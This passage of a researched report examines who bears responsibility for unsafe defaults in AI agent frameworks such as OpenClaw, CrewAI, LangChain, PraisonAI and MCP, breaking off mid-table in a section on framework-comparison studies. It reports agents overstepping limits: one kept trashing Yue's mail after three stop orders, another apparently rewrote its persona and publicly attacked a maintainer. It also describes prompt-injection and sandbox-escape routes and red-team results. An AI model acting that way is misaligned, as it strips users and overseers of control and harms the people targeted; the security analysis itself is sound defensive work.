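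OpenClaw's developers chose to give agents that permission, and other developers have chosen differently. In moo-agent, a smaller project, the original `SOUL.md` can't change and the agent can only add entries to a separate file, according to the project's documentation, *moo.agent.soul*. An added rule could still do harm, but the owner could see what was new and remove it. OpenClaw's default relies on the agent to report its own edits. If MJ Rathbun did rewrite its personality, either it didn't report the change or the operator ignored the report.

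Persona text can also outlast the framework it came from. Nous Research's *Openclaw Migration* describes a tool that copies OpenClaw users' `SOUL.md` files and memories into another framework, Hermes Agent. A later correction to OpenClaw's template wouldn't reach those copies.

### The inbox that an agent deleted

In posts that Willison reproduced on 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, says she asked her OpenClaw agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which, she wrote, the agent "lost my original instruction".

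Yue's screenshot shows the agent running commands to find old messages and move them to the trash. In one note, the agent proposed trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue asked what it was doing, then told it three times to stop, but the commands continued. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it.

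Accounts of the damage vary. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports, in an AI-generated summary, that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent tried to delete them. Yue described watching it quickly delete her inbox, so it probably did delete some messages. Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days, so she may have been able to recover them.

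Yue's explanation is plausible, but it is a user's diagnosis. CoClaw, an unofficial site about OpenClaw, points out that nobody has independently confirmed her exact setup or that compaction removed the instruction. Yue herself wasn't certain of the whole cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and wondered whether she had missed one.

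Compaction also can't fully explain what happened. OpenClaw's default `AGENTS.md` included a rule against running destructive commands without asking, and the framework should have supplied that file again after compaction. Yue's edits may have removed the rule, or the model may not have treated moving mail to the trash as destructive, especially since the same template recommends the trash over permanent deletion.

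The loss of an old instruction also doesn't explain why three new ones had no effect. A stop command needs to work whether or not the model reads and follows it. CoClaw notes that OpenClaw already treated stopping an agent and approving its actions as separate problems.

The OpenClaw project is not known to have responded publicly to Yue's case. The AI Incident Database lists Steinberger among the alleged developers and Yue among both the alleged deployers and the people harmed.

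### Memory stores with their own maintainers

OpenClaw stores its memory in files beside the agent. Many other agents use a separate database, which has its own maintainers and defaults. Redis, a fast general-purpose database, is a common choice. Chroma and Qdrant, which let software search text by meaning, are also common. Mem0 is a library that extracts facts from conversations and saves them in a store such as Qdrant.

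For years Redis accepted connections from anyone who could reach it over the network. Since version 3.2, released in 2016, a new installation has refused connections from other machines until its owner sets a password or changes the network settings. The official Docker image turns this protection off so that other containers can connect, so an integrator who publishes the port without setting a password exposes the database. OpenClaw made much the same compromise in its Docker file.

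Self-hosted Qdrant starts without a login and accepts connections from any network, and its documentation warns users about this. Chroma's server also starts without a login, and version 1.0 removed its built-in login options in 2025, leaving access control to whatever the integrator puts in front of the server. Mem0 relies on its underlying database for much of its protection, so an integrator may have to check the defaults of both.

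Counts of exposed servers are weak evidence of how many agents are exposed. In October 2025, the cloud security company Wiz counted about 330,000 Redis servers on the public internet, about 60,000 of which had no login. Redis also stores website sessions, job queues and other data, so an open port doesn't show whether a server holds an agent's memory.

A password wouldn't stop hostile text that arrives through the agent itself, such as the stranger's email about forwarding the clinic's bookings, because the agent saves the text as a note using a valid login. To treat that note differently from one about a patient's preference for morning appointments, the framework has to record where each note came from and keep that label when it puts the note back into the model's input. The framework's maintainer or the integrator is responsible for that default, since the database's maintainer can't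 tell a booking preference from an attack.

### The operator and the template's author

The case for holding MJ Rathbun's operator solely responsible is simple. Daniel Feenberg, commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), wrote that an AI can no more assume responsibility than a typewriter can, so the blame belongs to the human. The operator gave the agent public accounts, told it not to ask before replying, barely read its output and left it running after the harm was obvious. OpenClaw's defaults recommended asking before posting publicly. Its personality guide also says that "personality is not permission to be sloppy" and that the tone of public replies should fit the setting.

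On this view, the template's author supplied only a few starting suggestions. The operator could rewrite every line, and someone apparently rewrote them all.

The other view starts from what the project supplied, including permission for the agent to change its own personality. In a published prompt, the project also told users to remove handbook-style rules, and its guide lists "maintain professionalism at all times" as an example of a bad one. After the attack, the operator asked for professionalism. Steinberger could foresee trouble with public posts, because his own templates included warnings about them. Three months after an agent with much of the Molty prompt in its personality file attacked someone, the project still included that prompt in the documentation for version 2026.5.7, as OpenClaw's published package shows.

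The second view establishes that the maintainer bears some responsibility, but not an equal share. The Molty prompt was optional, so whoever applied it chose to, and the project's texts contain nothing about refusing to stand down. The strongest complaint against the maintainer is that OpenClaw kept its rules on public conduct in text that the agent could edit, beside a recommendation to delete anything that sounded corporate. Locking those few lines, or automatically recording changes to them, would have taken little work.

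Neither measure would necessarily have protected Shambaugh. Requiring approval before each public post would have been more effective, but an operator who was already telling the agent not to ask would probably have turned that step off. A similar step before each deletion could have protected Yue, because she wanted to approve each one and had said so. A mail wrapper that required her click would still have blocked unapproved deletions after the model lost her instruction.

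The maintainer therefore bears more responsibility in Yue's case, if her explanation is right. She tested the agent on a small inbox first, and an ordinary user couldn't be expected to know that the agent might lose a safety instruction when working on a larger one. Yue is an alignment researcher and had edited the agent's files, so she was better able than most users to see that an instruction in a chat is a weak control. But a framework that shortens conversations automatically needs a way to preserve the limits its users set, and only its developers can build that into every installation.

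MJ Rathbun's operator published an account of what happened and apologized "if" the experiment had harmed Shambaugh, but stayed anonymous. Shambaugh therefore has no known person to pursue, whatever his legal rights over damage to his reputation. He has called for rules that would make agents traceable to their operators and require platforms to enforce this. GitHub, which hosted both MJ Rathbun's account and the dispute, would be an obvious place to start. Yue had to stop her agent herself, and there is no report that anyone compensated her or Shambaugh.

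## Unsafe defaults in CrewAI, LangChain and PraisonAI

Most people who install OpenClaw also run it themselves. But CrewAI, LangChain and PraisonAI are orchestration libraries that developers use to build agents for others, so an unsafe default in one of them can end up in a product whose operator has never heard of the library. Between December 2025 and May 2026, security advisories about such defaults appeared for all three. The maintainers fixed the defaults in different ways, and developers who had built on the libraries bore much of the burden.

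### CrewAI's missing sandbox

CrewAI splits a job among several agents. Its Code Interpreter Tool let those agents run Python code they had written, for example to total a month of the clinic's appointments. A prompt injection can influence that code, so CrewAI designed the tool to run it inside a Docker container. If the tool could not reach Docker, it used a restricted form of Python.

The fallback kept applications working on machines without Docker, but it was much weaker than a container. It only blocked a list of Python modules that CrewAI considered dangerous, and the list left out a module that lets Python call C code. An attacker could use that module to run commands outside the sandbox.

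Suppose an integrator tests the clinic's agent on a laptop that has Docker, then installs it on a server that doesn't. Because the tool fails open, the agent still totals the appointments, and nobody at the clinic notices a difference. According to CrewAI's documentation page *CodeInterpreterTool*, the tool printed which method it had chosen, but a receptionist won't be reading a server's output. CrewAI later called the fallback "silent".

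Yarden Porat of the security company Cyata found this weakness and three related ones. CrewAI learned of them on 5 January 2026, according to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US-government-sponsored group that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. CERT/CC published note VU#221883, *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026), on 30 March. The note attributes three of the four flaws to improper default configuration, and SecurityWeek's *CrewAI Vulnerabilities Expose Devices to Hacking* repeats that attribution.

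The attribution to defaults is doubtful for two of the three flaws. One CrewAI tool read files without checking where they were, and others fetched web addresses without checking whether they led to private systems. Both flaws look more like coding errors. The third flaw is the fallback. CERT/CC attributes the fourth to the code tool itself, but it also depended on the fallback, so an unsafe default was involved in two of the four flaws.

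An attacker could exploit the fallback only if a developer had enabled code execution or added the tool. CrewAI also replied that its documentation described the fallback, and that users who needed strict isolation should make sure Docker was available. That is reasonable, but the same documentation said the container would keep code safe "regardless of its content" and described the fallback as having strict restrictions, so an integrator who read it would have learned that the fallback existed but not how weak it was.

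CrewAI first planned to block more modules and to consider stopping when Docker was unavailable. Its *Changelog* records a fix for the sandbox escape on 15 March. CrewAI ultimately removed the tool in version 1.14.0, released on 7 April, which also added checks on file paths and web addresses. The release came three months after CrewAI learned of the flaws and eight days after CERT/CC published its note.

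On 20 May, CrewAI stated that its current releases fix all four flaws, and the changelog supports this. The main text of CERT/CC's note still warns that no complete patch is available, so an operator who doesn't read on to the vendor's statement will wrongly conclude that there is no full fix.

The changelog lists the tool's removal under "Refactoring", a heading developers normally use for internal code cleanup. Its entries for the preceding weeks contain no warning. CrewAI now directs users to external sandbox services such as E2B, which requires an API key, so an integrator who relied on a free local tool needs an account with another company. CrewAI was still removing the old tool from its documentation examples after 27 August.

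### AutoGen's stricter default

AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for agents that work together, had dealt with the same problem in January 2024. Its agents ran code by default, directly on the user's machine unless the user specified otherwise. Version 0.2.8 changed the default for `use_docker` to true. If Docker isn't running, AutoGen stops with an error.

AutoGen (2024) explained that new users in particular could easily overlook the risk of running code locally. It also acknowledged that some people trying the software would not care, and let them turn off the sandbox for a single agent or for all agents at once. Running without a sandbox is less safe than CrewAI's fallback, but AutoGen users have to choose it, whereas a CrewAI user could lose the container without knowing it.

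The change broke existing programs on computers without Docker, but AutoGen's maintainers had warned about it at the top of the release notes for the previous version, 0.2.7, which the update-tracking site NewReleases reproduces. The notes in NewReleases' *pypi pyautogen 0.2.8* list the new default first among the breaking changes.

AG2, a project that continues AutoGen's code, has kept the Docker default and describes running code locally as "not recommended". Its documentation also includes advice for users whose agents have trouble installing packages or connecting to Docker. A user who keeps hitting those errors will be tempted to turn Docker off and leave it off, so even a strict default depends on the sandbox being easy to run.

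### LangChain's saved secrets

In LangChain, an unsafe default became dangerous in combination with a coding error.

An agent built on LangChain often saves data, such as its conversation history, as text and rebuilds it later. Some of the saved objects need API keys, the passwords that programs use for online services. Developers usually keep these keys in environment variables, which are values held outside the code. To keep the keys out of the saved text, LangChain writes a placeholder that names the variable. When LangChain loaded the text, it replaced each placeholder with the real key by default, so a developer could use a saved agent without supplying the keys again.

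The coding error was in the saving step. LangChain recognises its own objects by a reserved marker, but it failed to neutralise that marker in data from elsewhere. Outside text could therefore pass for a genuine placeholder, which LangChain would fill in with the key by default. According to LangChain's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's vulnerability database entry *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), the most common route was through the extra fields that accompany a model's reply, which a prompt injection can influence. At the clinic, a hostile email might lead the agent to load its calendar password into a conversation record, where a later step could expose it.

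The advisory lists twelve ways an application could be vulnerable. In several of them, LangChain's own functions saved and reloaded the data. An integrator could be exposed without calling the loading function or knowing about its `secrets_from_env` setting, so it would be unfair to blame integrators for not checking that default.

Porat had found this flaw too, as he recounts in Cyata's *All I Want for Christmas is Your Secrets*. Findings from two other researchers led LangChain to tighten the loading step as well. It published the advisory, CVE-2025-68664, on 23 December 2025, with fixes in versions 1.2.5 and 0.3.81. Besides correcting the saving error, LangChain changed three defaults:

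- It set `secrets_from_env` to false, so loading no longer reads keys from the environment unless the developer asks for it.
- It added an allowlist of the kinds of object that it will rebuild.
- It blocked templates written in Jinja2, a template language that can run arbitrary code.

LangChain needed stricter defaults for loading as well as a fix for the saving error. The fix alone would probably have broken very little, and it would have protected applications that load only what they saved themselves. But some of the twelve cases involve text that somebody else wrote, such as a shared configuration from LangChain's public hub. An attacker can write that text by hand, so safer saving doesn't help in those cases.

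### The cost of breaking changes

LangChain told most users they would not need to change anything. Other integrators have to add any custom objects their application rebuilds to the allowlist, lift the block on Jinja2 if they use it, and turn automatic key loading back on if they relied on it. Each change may take only a line of code, but someone has to find where to make it and test the result, and the release came out two days before Christmas.

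It is hard to tell how many applications broke, because the advisory gives no estimate and its two descriptions of the new default allowlist are difficult to reconcile. One passage limits the allowlist to objects in LangChain's core package. Another says that connectors to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which LangChain distributes separately, will load without changes.

LangChain wrote the fix and a migration guide. It also repaired the older 0.3 series, so integrators who had not moved to version 1 could get the fix without a larger upgrade. Integrators had to do the remaining work, though they hadn't caused the problem. That division is defensible because only the integrator knows which custom objects its application needs. Keeping the old default would instead have left operators with a hidden risk of losing their keys.

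A breaking change can also backfire, because an integrator without time to adapt may stay on the old release, which still works but remains vulnerable. LangChain and AutoGen reduced that danger by letting developers restore the old behaviour, although those who do may never adopt the new default. CrewAI avoided that problem by removing its code tool, but this gives anyone who depends on the tool a stronger reason not to upgrade. AutoGen's approach looks best for a planned change, but a maintainer fixing a flaw that attackers could already use has less time to give advance notice.

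### PraisonAI's open servers

PraisonAI is a smaller framework that combines its own agents with AutoGen and CrewAI, according to *praisonai*, an entry on the package-tracking site DepScope. It included an older server that let other programs start an agent over the network. The server's code turned login off, and operators had to edit that code to turn it on. If an operator launched the server directly, it also listened on 0.0.0.0, which means every network interface on the machine. These defaults made the server quick to try, since nobody had to create or send a token.

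Anyone who could reach the server could list the operator's agents and start the workflow the operator had set up. They could not give the agents new instructions, because the server ignored the content of their message, according to the advisory in OSV's *GHSA-6rmh-7xcm-cpxj* (2026). The damage therefore depended on the workflow. A stranger might run up the operator's bill for the language model, or make the clinic's agent send patients the same reminder all night. The entry tags the flaw as both an insecure default and a missing login.

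The Hacker News (2026) credits the researcher Shmulik Cohen with reporting the flaw, which the maintainers fixed in version 4.6.34. But according to Rapid7, a PraisonAI command that generated a similar server for deployment left the login off until version 4.6.40. The server code quoted in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-465* (2026) listens only on the local machine, although the advisory describes the server as reachable over the network for anyone who follows the quickstart. The 0.0.0.0 setting, which opens the server to the network, comes from a sample configuration file. As with OpenClaw, exposure depended on which instructions the operator followed.

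Two more parts of PraisonAI had the same problem. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34952* (2026), from 1 April, describes a gateway that let anyone send any message to agents without logging in. GitLab's *GHSA-x8cv-xmq7-p8xp* (2026), from 18 June, describes another server that accepted requests even with an obviously wrong token.

The case against PraisonAI's maintainers is stronger than the case against those of the other two libraries. After the April report, they had good reason to search the rest of their code for missing logins. One of their newer commands already listened only locally and supported a key, so they knew how to build a safer server. They also had many opportunities to change the default, since PraisonAI advertises more than 80 contributors and 600 releases in a year. DepScope lists only one maintainer for the package, which would normally be a good excuse for slow repairs, but it is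 a weaker one for a project this active.

### Less than four hours to respond

GitHub published the advisory for a flaw in PraisonAI's older server at 13:56 UTC on 11 May 2026. *CVE-2026-44338* (Clark, 2026), from the security company Sysdig, reports that a scanner looked for the flaw three hours and 44 minutes later, at 17:40, on a system the company uses to watch for attacks.

The scanner made two passes of about 70 requests each. It requested the list of agents but never started a workflow, and Clark thinks it was recording vulnerable machines for later use. This is good evidence that someone was looking for the flaw within hours, but it doesn't show that anyone was harmed that day.

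The starting point is also debatable. OSV's *CVE-2026-44338* (2026) dates the flaw's public record to 8 May, so whoever ran the scanner may have had a little over three days to prepare. Sysdig sells tools for detecting attacks, and the shorter interval helps it market them.

Either interval is too short for a duty to patch to protect most operators. For a clinic in Sydney, the advisory appeared at 11:56 p.m. and the scan began at 3:40 a.m. There may also have been no fixed version to install. Clark reports that the newest release at the time of publication was 4.6.33, which was still vulnerable, and the later OSV entry lists 4.6.33 as still the newest on 16 May. If both are right, even an operator who read the advisory immediately had no fix available for at least five days.

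An operator could still have stopped the server or closed its port within minutes of seeing the warning. It would be fair to require operators to keep such servers off the public internet, watch for security warnings and act on them promptly. A clinic that still had an open server in July would have little excuse. But maintainers can't use that requirement to excuse the original default, because operators had no warning until the flaw was public. Maintainers can also help by releasing the fix before the advisory.

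PraisonAI was hard to keep up with because it had 600 releases a year, and few operators could tell which ones mattered for security. DepScope's page for version 4.6.35 calls it "safe to use" and lists no known vulnerabilities, although that version still generated servers that required no login. The page may be older than the second advisory, but it would have wrongly reassured an operator who checked it after upgrading.

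Operators may also be unable to tell whether anyone used the flaw. Clark points out that a stranger's request looks the same as a legitimate one in the application's logs. He recommends checking the bill from the model provider and replacing any passwords in the agent's configuration. The clinic might therefore know that its server had been open but not whether there was a breach to tell its patients about.

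### How far one upstream change reaches

The party able to act fastest was not always the one with the widest reach.

| Library | Who could act fastest | What one upstream change reaches |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | Integrators, by disabling the code tool | Applications that upgrade, though those using the tool need new code |
| LangChain | LangChain, whose own functions loaded the data | Potentially about 272,000 dependent projects on GitHub |
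| PraisonAI | Maintainers before disclosure; operators afterwards, by closing the port | About 32,500 downloads a week, but not necessarily existing configurations |
| AutoGen | AutoGen's maintainers, with one release's notice | Programs that upgrade, except where users have opted out |

The LangChain figure, from Wang, Xu and colleagues' survey, counts code projects. Some are probably abandoned, and others run in many places. Downloads don't measure deployments any better, since one operator may download the same package many times. Still, based on these figures, a change in LangChain probably reaches far more agents than a change in PraisonAI.

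A fix may also have to pass through several projects. CrewAI updated its version of LangChain's core package for security reasons in March and May 2026. An operator whose product depends on both libraries may have to wait for LangChain to release a fix, for CrewAI to adopt it and for the integrator to ship an update. Harmful code can spread by the same route, as it did when LiteLLM, another library that CrewAI uses, was compromised.

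An operator who upgrades may still keep the old default. PraisonAI's sample configuration file explicitly turned login off, so an operator's saved copy could override a safer default in a later version. A warning when the server starts would help, but early versions of the deployment command gave none.

These limits are a reason to change an unsafe default early, while few applications depend on it. AutoGen did this at version 0.2.8. PraisonAI shipped its open server in hundreds of releases, from version 2.5.6 to 4.6.33, and any operator who deployed one of those releases had to learn of the flaw and upgrade.

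## The Model Context Protocol dispute over who must check commands

CrewAI, LangChain and PraisonAI all eventually changed the defaults that researchers had reported to them, but those responsible for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) declined to. MCP's official code can start a tool on the machine where an application runs. By default, it runs whatever command the application supplies, without checking that the command starts a tool. In April 2026, the security company OX Security called this a flaw affecting up to 200,000 servers. Anthropic, which created MCP, told OX that the behaviour was "expected".

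### How MCP starts a tool

MCP splits the work of a tool wrapper between a client, which is part of the AI application, and a server, a small separate program that provides the tools. A developer who writes a calendar server for the physiotherapy clinic can therefore use it with any application that supports MCP.

A server can run elsewhere and receive requests over the web, or it can run on the same machine as the client. The local mode is called stdio, for "standard input and output". According to Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client launches the server, writes messages to its input, one per line, and reads the replies from its output.

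The application gives the client a command for the program it should launch, usually from a configuration file. MCP's official software development kits, which are ready-made code for adding the protocol to an application, pass that command to the operating system, which runs it with the application's own permissions. If the command starts something other than an MCP server, the kit returns an error, but only after the command has run. That order is hard to reverse, because a program can't respond as an MCP server until it is running.

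In local mode, the server doesn't need to listen on a network port, so strangers can't connect to it as they could to OpenClaw's control panels. Local mode also suited MCP's original purpose. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, describes that purpose as connecting a single application, such as Claude Desktop, to a process on the same computer. In that setup, the computer's owner chose the command and could already run any other.

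The danger arises when someone else can influence the command. Suppose the company that built the clinic's booking product runs it as a website, with a settings page where customers can connect their own tools. If that page accepts a launch command, any customer can run programs on a server that holds other clinics' data.

### What OX Security reported

OX's research began with GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let developers set up a custom local server, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*. OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026 and published its findings on 15 April. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes the problem as a design decision rather than a traditional coding error. All ten official kits, for Python, TypeScript, Java, Kotlin, C#, Go, PHP, Ruby, Rust and Swift, share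 this design, according to CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026).

By publication, OX had made more than 30 reports to individual projects, and ten of the flaws had CVEs, the public identifiers for known security flaws. OX wrote that the problem allowed it to take over thousands of public servers, but it reports running commands on only six live services. Its posts don't describe an attacker harming anyone this way.

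The figure of 150 million downloads appears to be the sum of three packages' downloads. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that quotes the full report, gives 73 million for MCP's Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, a library for building MCP software, which total 152 million. But FastMCP depends on the official kit, so a developer who installs it normally downloads both and is counted twice. The total also includes developers who never let outsiders influence a launch command.

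The estimate of 200,000 servers is weaker. OX found 7,374 vulnerable servers through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and doesn't explain in its announcement how it reached a number 27 times as large. Local servers that Shodan can't see may account for some of the difference. The training company Practical DevSecOps cites a third-hand figure that 86% of MCP servers run on developers' own machines. Outsiders are least likely to control the launch commands of those servers.

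### Who said what

Most of what is known about Anthropic's position comes from OX. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* treats "expected" as Anthropic's only on-the-record response and attributes the phrase "secure default" to OX. Anthropic had issued no separate statement and did not answer VentureBeat's request for comment.

According to flyingpenguin's copy of the longer reply in OX's report, Anthropic wrote that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". If OX copied the reply accurately, the phrase is Anthropic's own. The word "expected" also reached the public through OX, so neither quotation has been independently confirmed.

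Whether local mode is "secure by default" depends on the user. For someone at a laptop, it comes close, since it opens no port and runs nothing until the owner supplies a command. An integrator building a website gets much less protection, because passing a customer's text to the kit is dangerous and the code for doing so looks the same as the code for a safe command.

Several other maintainers took Anthropic's side. FastMCP's maintainers replied that it starts a subprocess "by design, per the MCP specification", and LangChain replied that application authors must check input from untrusted sources. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* also lists Amazon, NVIDIA and the makers of several coding assistants among those that rejected its findings. Some argued that their products exist to run users' code, others that they supplied only the connection, and others that a sandbox contained the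 damage. OX accepted the point about sandboxes but noted that an attacker could still use the computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

LangChain had changed its defaults over the saved secrets, but its different response here is defensible because the integrator has to write the code that passes outside text to the launcher. FastMCP's reply is less satisfactory because it justifies one maintainer's default by pointing to another's.

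### Whether the kits could have checked

OX argued that a fix in the protocol would have "instantly protected millions of downstream users". Its proposals included a list of approved programs, a warning setting for risky commands, and a rule that the kits start only servers described in a manifest, which is a file that lists in advance what may run.

A list of approved programs is easy to implement. The agent library llmist already has one, and its `trust` setting lets owners start programs that aren't on the list, so a check need not break the feature. Deciding what to approve is harder. Many MCP servers start through general-purpose programs that can run almost anything, such as Python or npx, which downloads and runs JavaScript packages. llmist's *MCP Security* calls the list necessary but not sufficient, because an approved npx can still install a malicious package with a name close to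 a real one.

Flowise and Upsonic, two tools for building agents, already used lists of approved programs when OX tested them. OX got past both by using an approved program to run an unapproved command. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* presents Flowise as evidence that ad hoc filtering is insufficient, and flyingpenguin concludes that Anthropic can't fairly leave command checking to developers. But the case is equally strong evidence against putting an approved list in the kits, because that list would have to include many of the same programs. OX also wanted the kits to block specific dangerous programs by name, but CrewAI's similar list of forbidden Python modules failed because it missed one.

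The warning setting would cover safe and unsafe commands alike, because a kit receives the command as plain text, with nothing to show whether the integrator wrote it or a stranger typed it. In OX's own example, a developer turns on `allow_unsafe_command_execution` for an ordinary, safe purpose, starting a fixed Python script. If everyone needs the setting, tutorials will include it and developers will copy it without thinking. Still, it would warn integrators while they were writing the code, when they could most easily choose another design.

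OX's most promising suggestion was that developers define the permitted commands in advance and users choose only from those. The kits could make this the normal way to start a server and give the unrestricted version an alarming name, as OpenClaw did with its "dangerously" settings. A customer of the clinic's booking company could then select a calendar server but could not type a command.

This change would have broken programs that accept free text, and their developers would have had to rewrite them or opt out. It would not have protected everyone instantly because, like LangChain's new defaults, it would have reached only the applications that upgraded. An upstream fix was possible and would probably have prevented many later mistakes, but OX overstated how much a single change could do for software already in use.

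### What the affected projects did

The table gives OX's account of five projects' responses, with the most direct fix for each.

| Product | How an outsider could influence the command | Most direct fix | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Logged-in users could enter any command | Offer only preset servers | Fixed in version 1.83.7 |
| LangFlow | Any visitor could get a session and enter a command | Require a real login | Acknowledged the report after nine weeks |
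| Upsonic | Approved programs could run other commands | Approve whole commands, not just program names | Added a warning |
| Windsurf | A web page could lead the agent to edit its own configuration | Show the user each edit and ask first | No fix listed |
| DocsGPT | The settings page hid local mode, but the server still accepted it | Remove local mode from the server | Fixed on its own hosted service |

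Several of these products had a second default that added to the danger. Anthropic did not choose that default in LangFlow or Windsurf. LangFlow gave a session to anyone who opened the page. Its developers meant it for local use, but OX found 915 copies on the public internet. Windsurf, a coding assistant, changed its MCP configuration without the user's approval, while its competitors required at least one click.

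OX's announcement lists three of the original ten CVEs as patched, one as having a warning and six only as reported. That is hard to reconcile with SecurityWeek's statement that the research had led to more than ten patched high and critical vulnerabilities. The announcement lists DocsGPT as patched, but OX's advisory confirms a fix only on the official website and still lists the latest open-source version, 0.15.0, as affected. A clinic running its own copy might have remained exposed.

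These results suggest that leaving the check to thousands of integrators works badly. CSO Online reports that few of the developers OX examined had tried to filter commands, and that those who had tried missed ways around their filters. OX was looking for vulnerable products, so its findings can't show what share of all integrators made the mistake. But they fit experiments in which programmers often left out security steps nobody had asked for. OX also lists a similar flaw that other researchers found in MCP Inspector, the protocol project's own testing tool. If people that close to the protocol could miss the problem, less experienced integrators could too.

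The protocol's text made the mistake more likely. Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025), part of the November 2025 specification, advised that clients "SHOULD support stdio whenever possible". This is sensible for a desktop program, but a developer of a hosted service who followed it would have let the service launch programs, which it may not have needed to do.

Integrators could have avoided the need for a perfect filter by refusing to accept commands from customers or by leaving local mode out of their hosted products. Not running a stranger's text as a command is one of the oldest rules of web security, and a company that breaks it on a server holding customer data bears most of the responsibility. The kits' maintainers bear some too, at least from January 2026, when OX told Anthropic about the problem. From then on they could foresee the mistake, and adding a clearer warning to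 the code would have taken little work.

### The comparison with installing software

ARMO, a security company, objects that OX singled out MCP for something developers' tools have done for years. Installing a software package can run a script, and opening a project folder can run instructions stored in it. ARMO accepts that the research is real but suggests that OX chose the example with Anthropic's name on it.

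In a comment on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*, someone who builds agent software for a living argued that restricting the launch command achieves nothing if an attacker also controls the program it starts, because the attacker can put the malicious code in the program. On this view, the user has to decide whether to trust the server, and marketplaces have to keep malicious servers out.

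The commenter is right about a person who installs a malicious server on a laptop, because checking the word "python" in a command won't reveal what the Python program does. OX's fourth proposal, that marketplaces require signed manifests from verified developers, would address that case better than a change in the kits. The marketplaces needed to improve, since nine of the eleven that OX tried accepted its test server.

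The comparison with installing a package doesn't hold for the web products. Someone who installs a package has authority over the computer and chooses to trust the package's author, but when a stranger enters a launch command on a company's website, nobody at the company has chosen to trust the command. The long history of similar tools is also a weak defence, because some of them have become stricter. The code editor VS Code now asks users whether they trust a folder before it runs the folder's tasks.

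Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* has a similar gap. It explains that the kits don't protect client and server from each other in local mode, because a malicious server can already run code once someone has started it. That reasoning covers only the client and the server, but in most of OX's cases an outsider chooses what the client starts.

### Who can change the default now

In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. The foundation's members include Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. OX made its first report a month after the donation, so Anthropic was answering for a protocol it no longer formally owned. Whether the foundation counts as an open-source software steward under EU law is a separate question.

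The donation changed less in practice than on paper. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic still maintains the official kits. According to the security policy, each kit has its own maintainers, who assess reports and coordinate with the others when a problem affects several kits. A Security Interest Group reviews wider concerns and, by Model Context Protocol's description of its role, passes them to whichever group is responsible for them.

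The kits' maintainers could probably add a launch check without waiting for a new specification. The current specification requires the client to launch the server as a subprocess, but not to accept every command. Changing the specification takes a formal proposal with a sponsor. If the project phased out unrestricted commands as a protocol feature, its new policy would require at least twelve months' notice before removal.

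In the first known response, Anthropic updated its security file after OX's initial report to advise caution with local-mode adapters, according to flyingpenguin, whose author promotes his own competing security tool. The security company Cantina points out that the project's guidance also treats setting up a local server as a code-execution risk that calls for the user's explicit consent and a sandbox. This is good advice for a desktop application, but a customer's consent doesn't protect the company whose server runs the command.

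The protocol's next revision, on 28 July 2026, did not change the default. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no limit on launch commands and doesn't include stdio among the features due for removal. The revision dropped the opening exchange between client and server and added a way for clients to query a server about what it supports, but a local client can still do so only after launching the program. Five of the official kits supported the new version by the time Copes described the changes in *Stateless MCP*.

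The July revision also weakens one argument for leaving the launcher alone. It broke compatibility with older clients and servers to make large deployments easier to run, so the maintainers were willing to disrupt integrators for a benefit they considered important enough.

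## Experiments and surveys on whether builders change defaults

MCP's maintainers left integrators to check launch commands. Whether that division of work was fair depends on how much a framework affects an agent's behaviour and how often builders change its default settings. Researchers have tested the first directly, but the evidence on the second is mostly indirect.

### The same model in different frameworks

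The simplest way to measure a framework's effect is to keep the model fixed and change the framework. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) did this in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* with AutoGen, CrewAI and a third framework, MetaGPT, changing the default settings as little as possible. They asked each system to open a file that contained an attack and counted how often it ran the attacker's code. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, CrewAI ran the code in 68% of trials and MetaGPT in 8%. AutoGen's rate was between 87% and 97%, depending on which of three orchestrators chose the next agent.

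The order changed when the attack came from a web page. MetaGPT then had the highest rate, 90%, against 62% for CrewAI and 58% to 73% for AutoGen, although the attack on CrewAI used different instructions. (The paper's averages across models appear to swap AutoGen's file and web results, so the rates for individual models are safer to use.)

Nguyen and Husain (2025), in *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, built the same university information system on AutoGen and on CrewAI, then gave each version 13 test prompts with each of five models. The AutoGen version refused 34 of 65 prompts and the CrewAI version 20. The most cautious model refused only two more of its 26 prompts than the least cautious. But the study ran each combination once, and one of the 13 prompts was a legitimate request for student data, so refusing it should not count as a success. The two versions also passed work between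 agents differently. AutoGen supports several methods, so part of the gap may come from the one the researchers chose.

AutoGen looked safer than CrewAI in this study but more dangerous in the file test, so neither result supports a general ranking. Both studies also used models that are now old.

*MASEval* (Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) contains the comparison closest to a test of defaults. It implements the same agent designs in three open-source frameworks and leaves each framework's built-in prompts, error handling and way of attaching tools unchanged. In one test, an attacking agent targeted a trip-planning agent. The table gives the share of attacks that the trip-planning agent resisted.

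| Framework | Gemini 3.0 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents | 84.8% | 90.1% | 86.2% |
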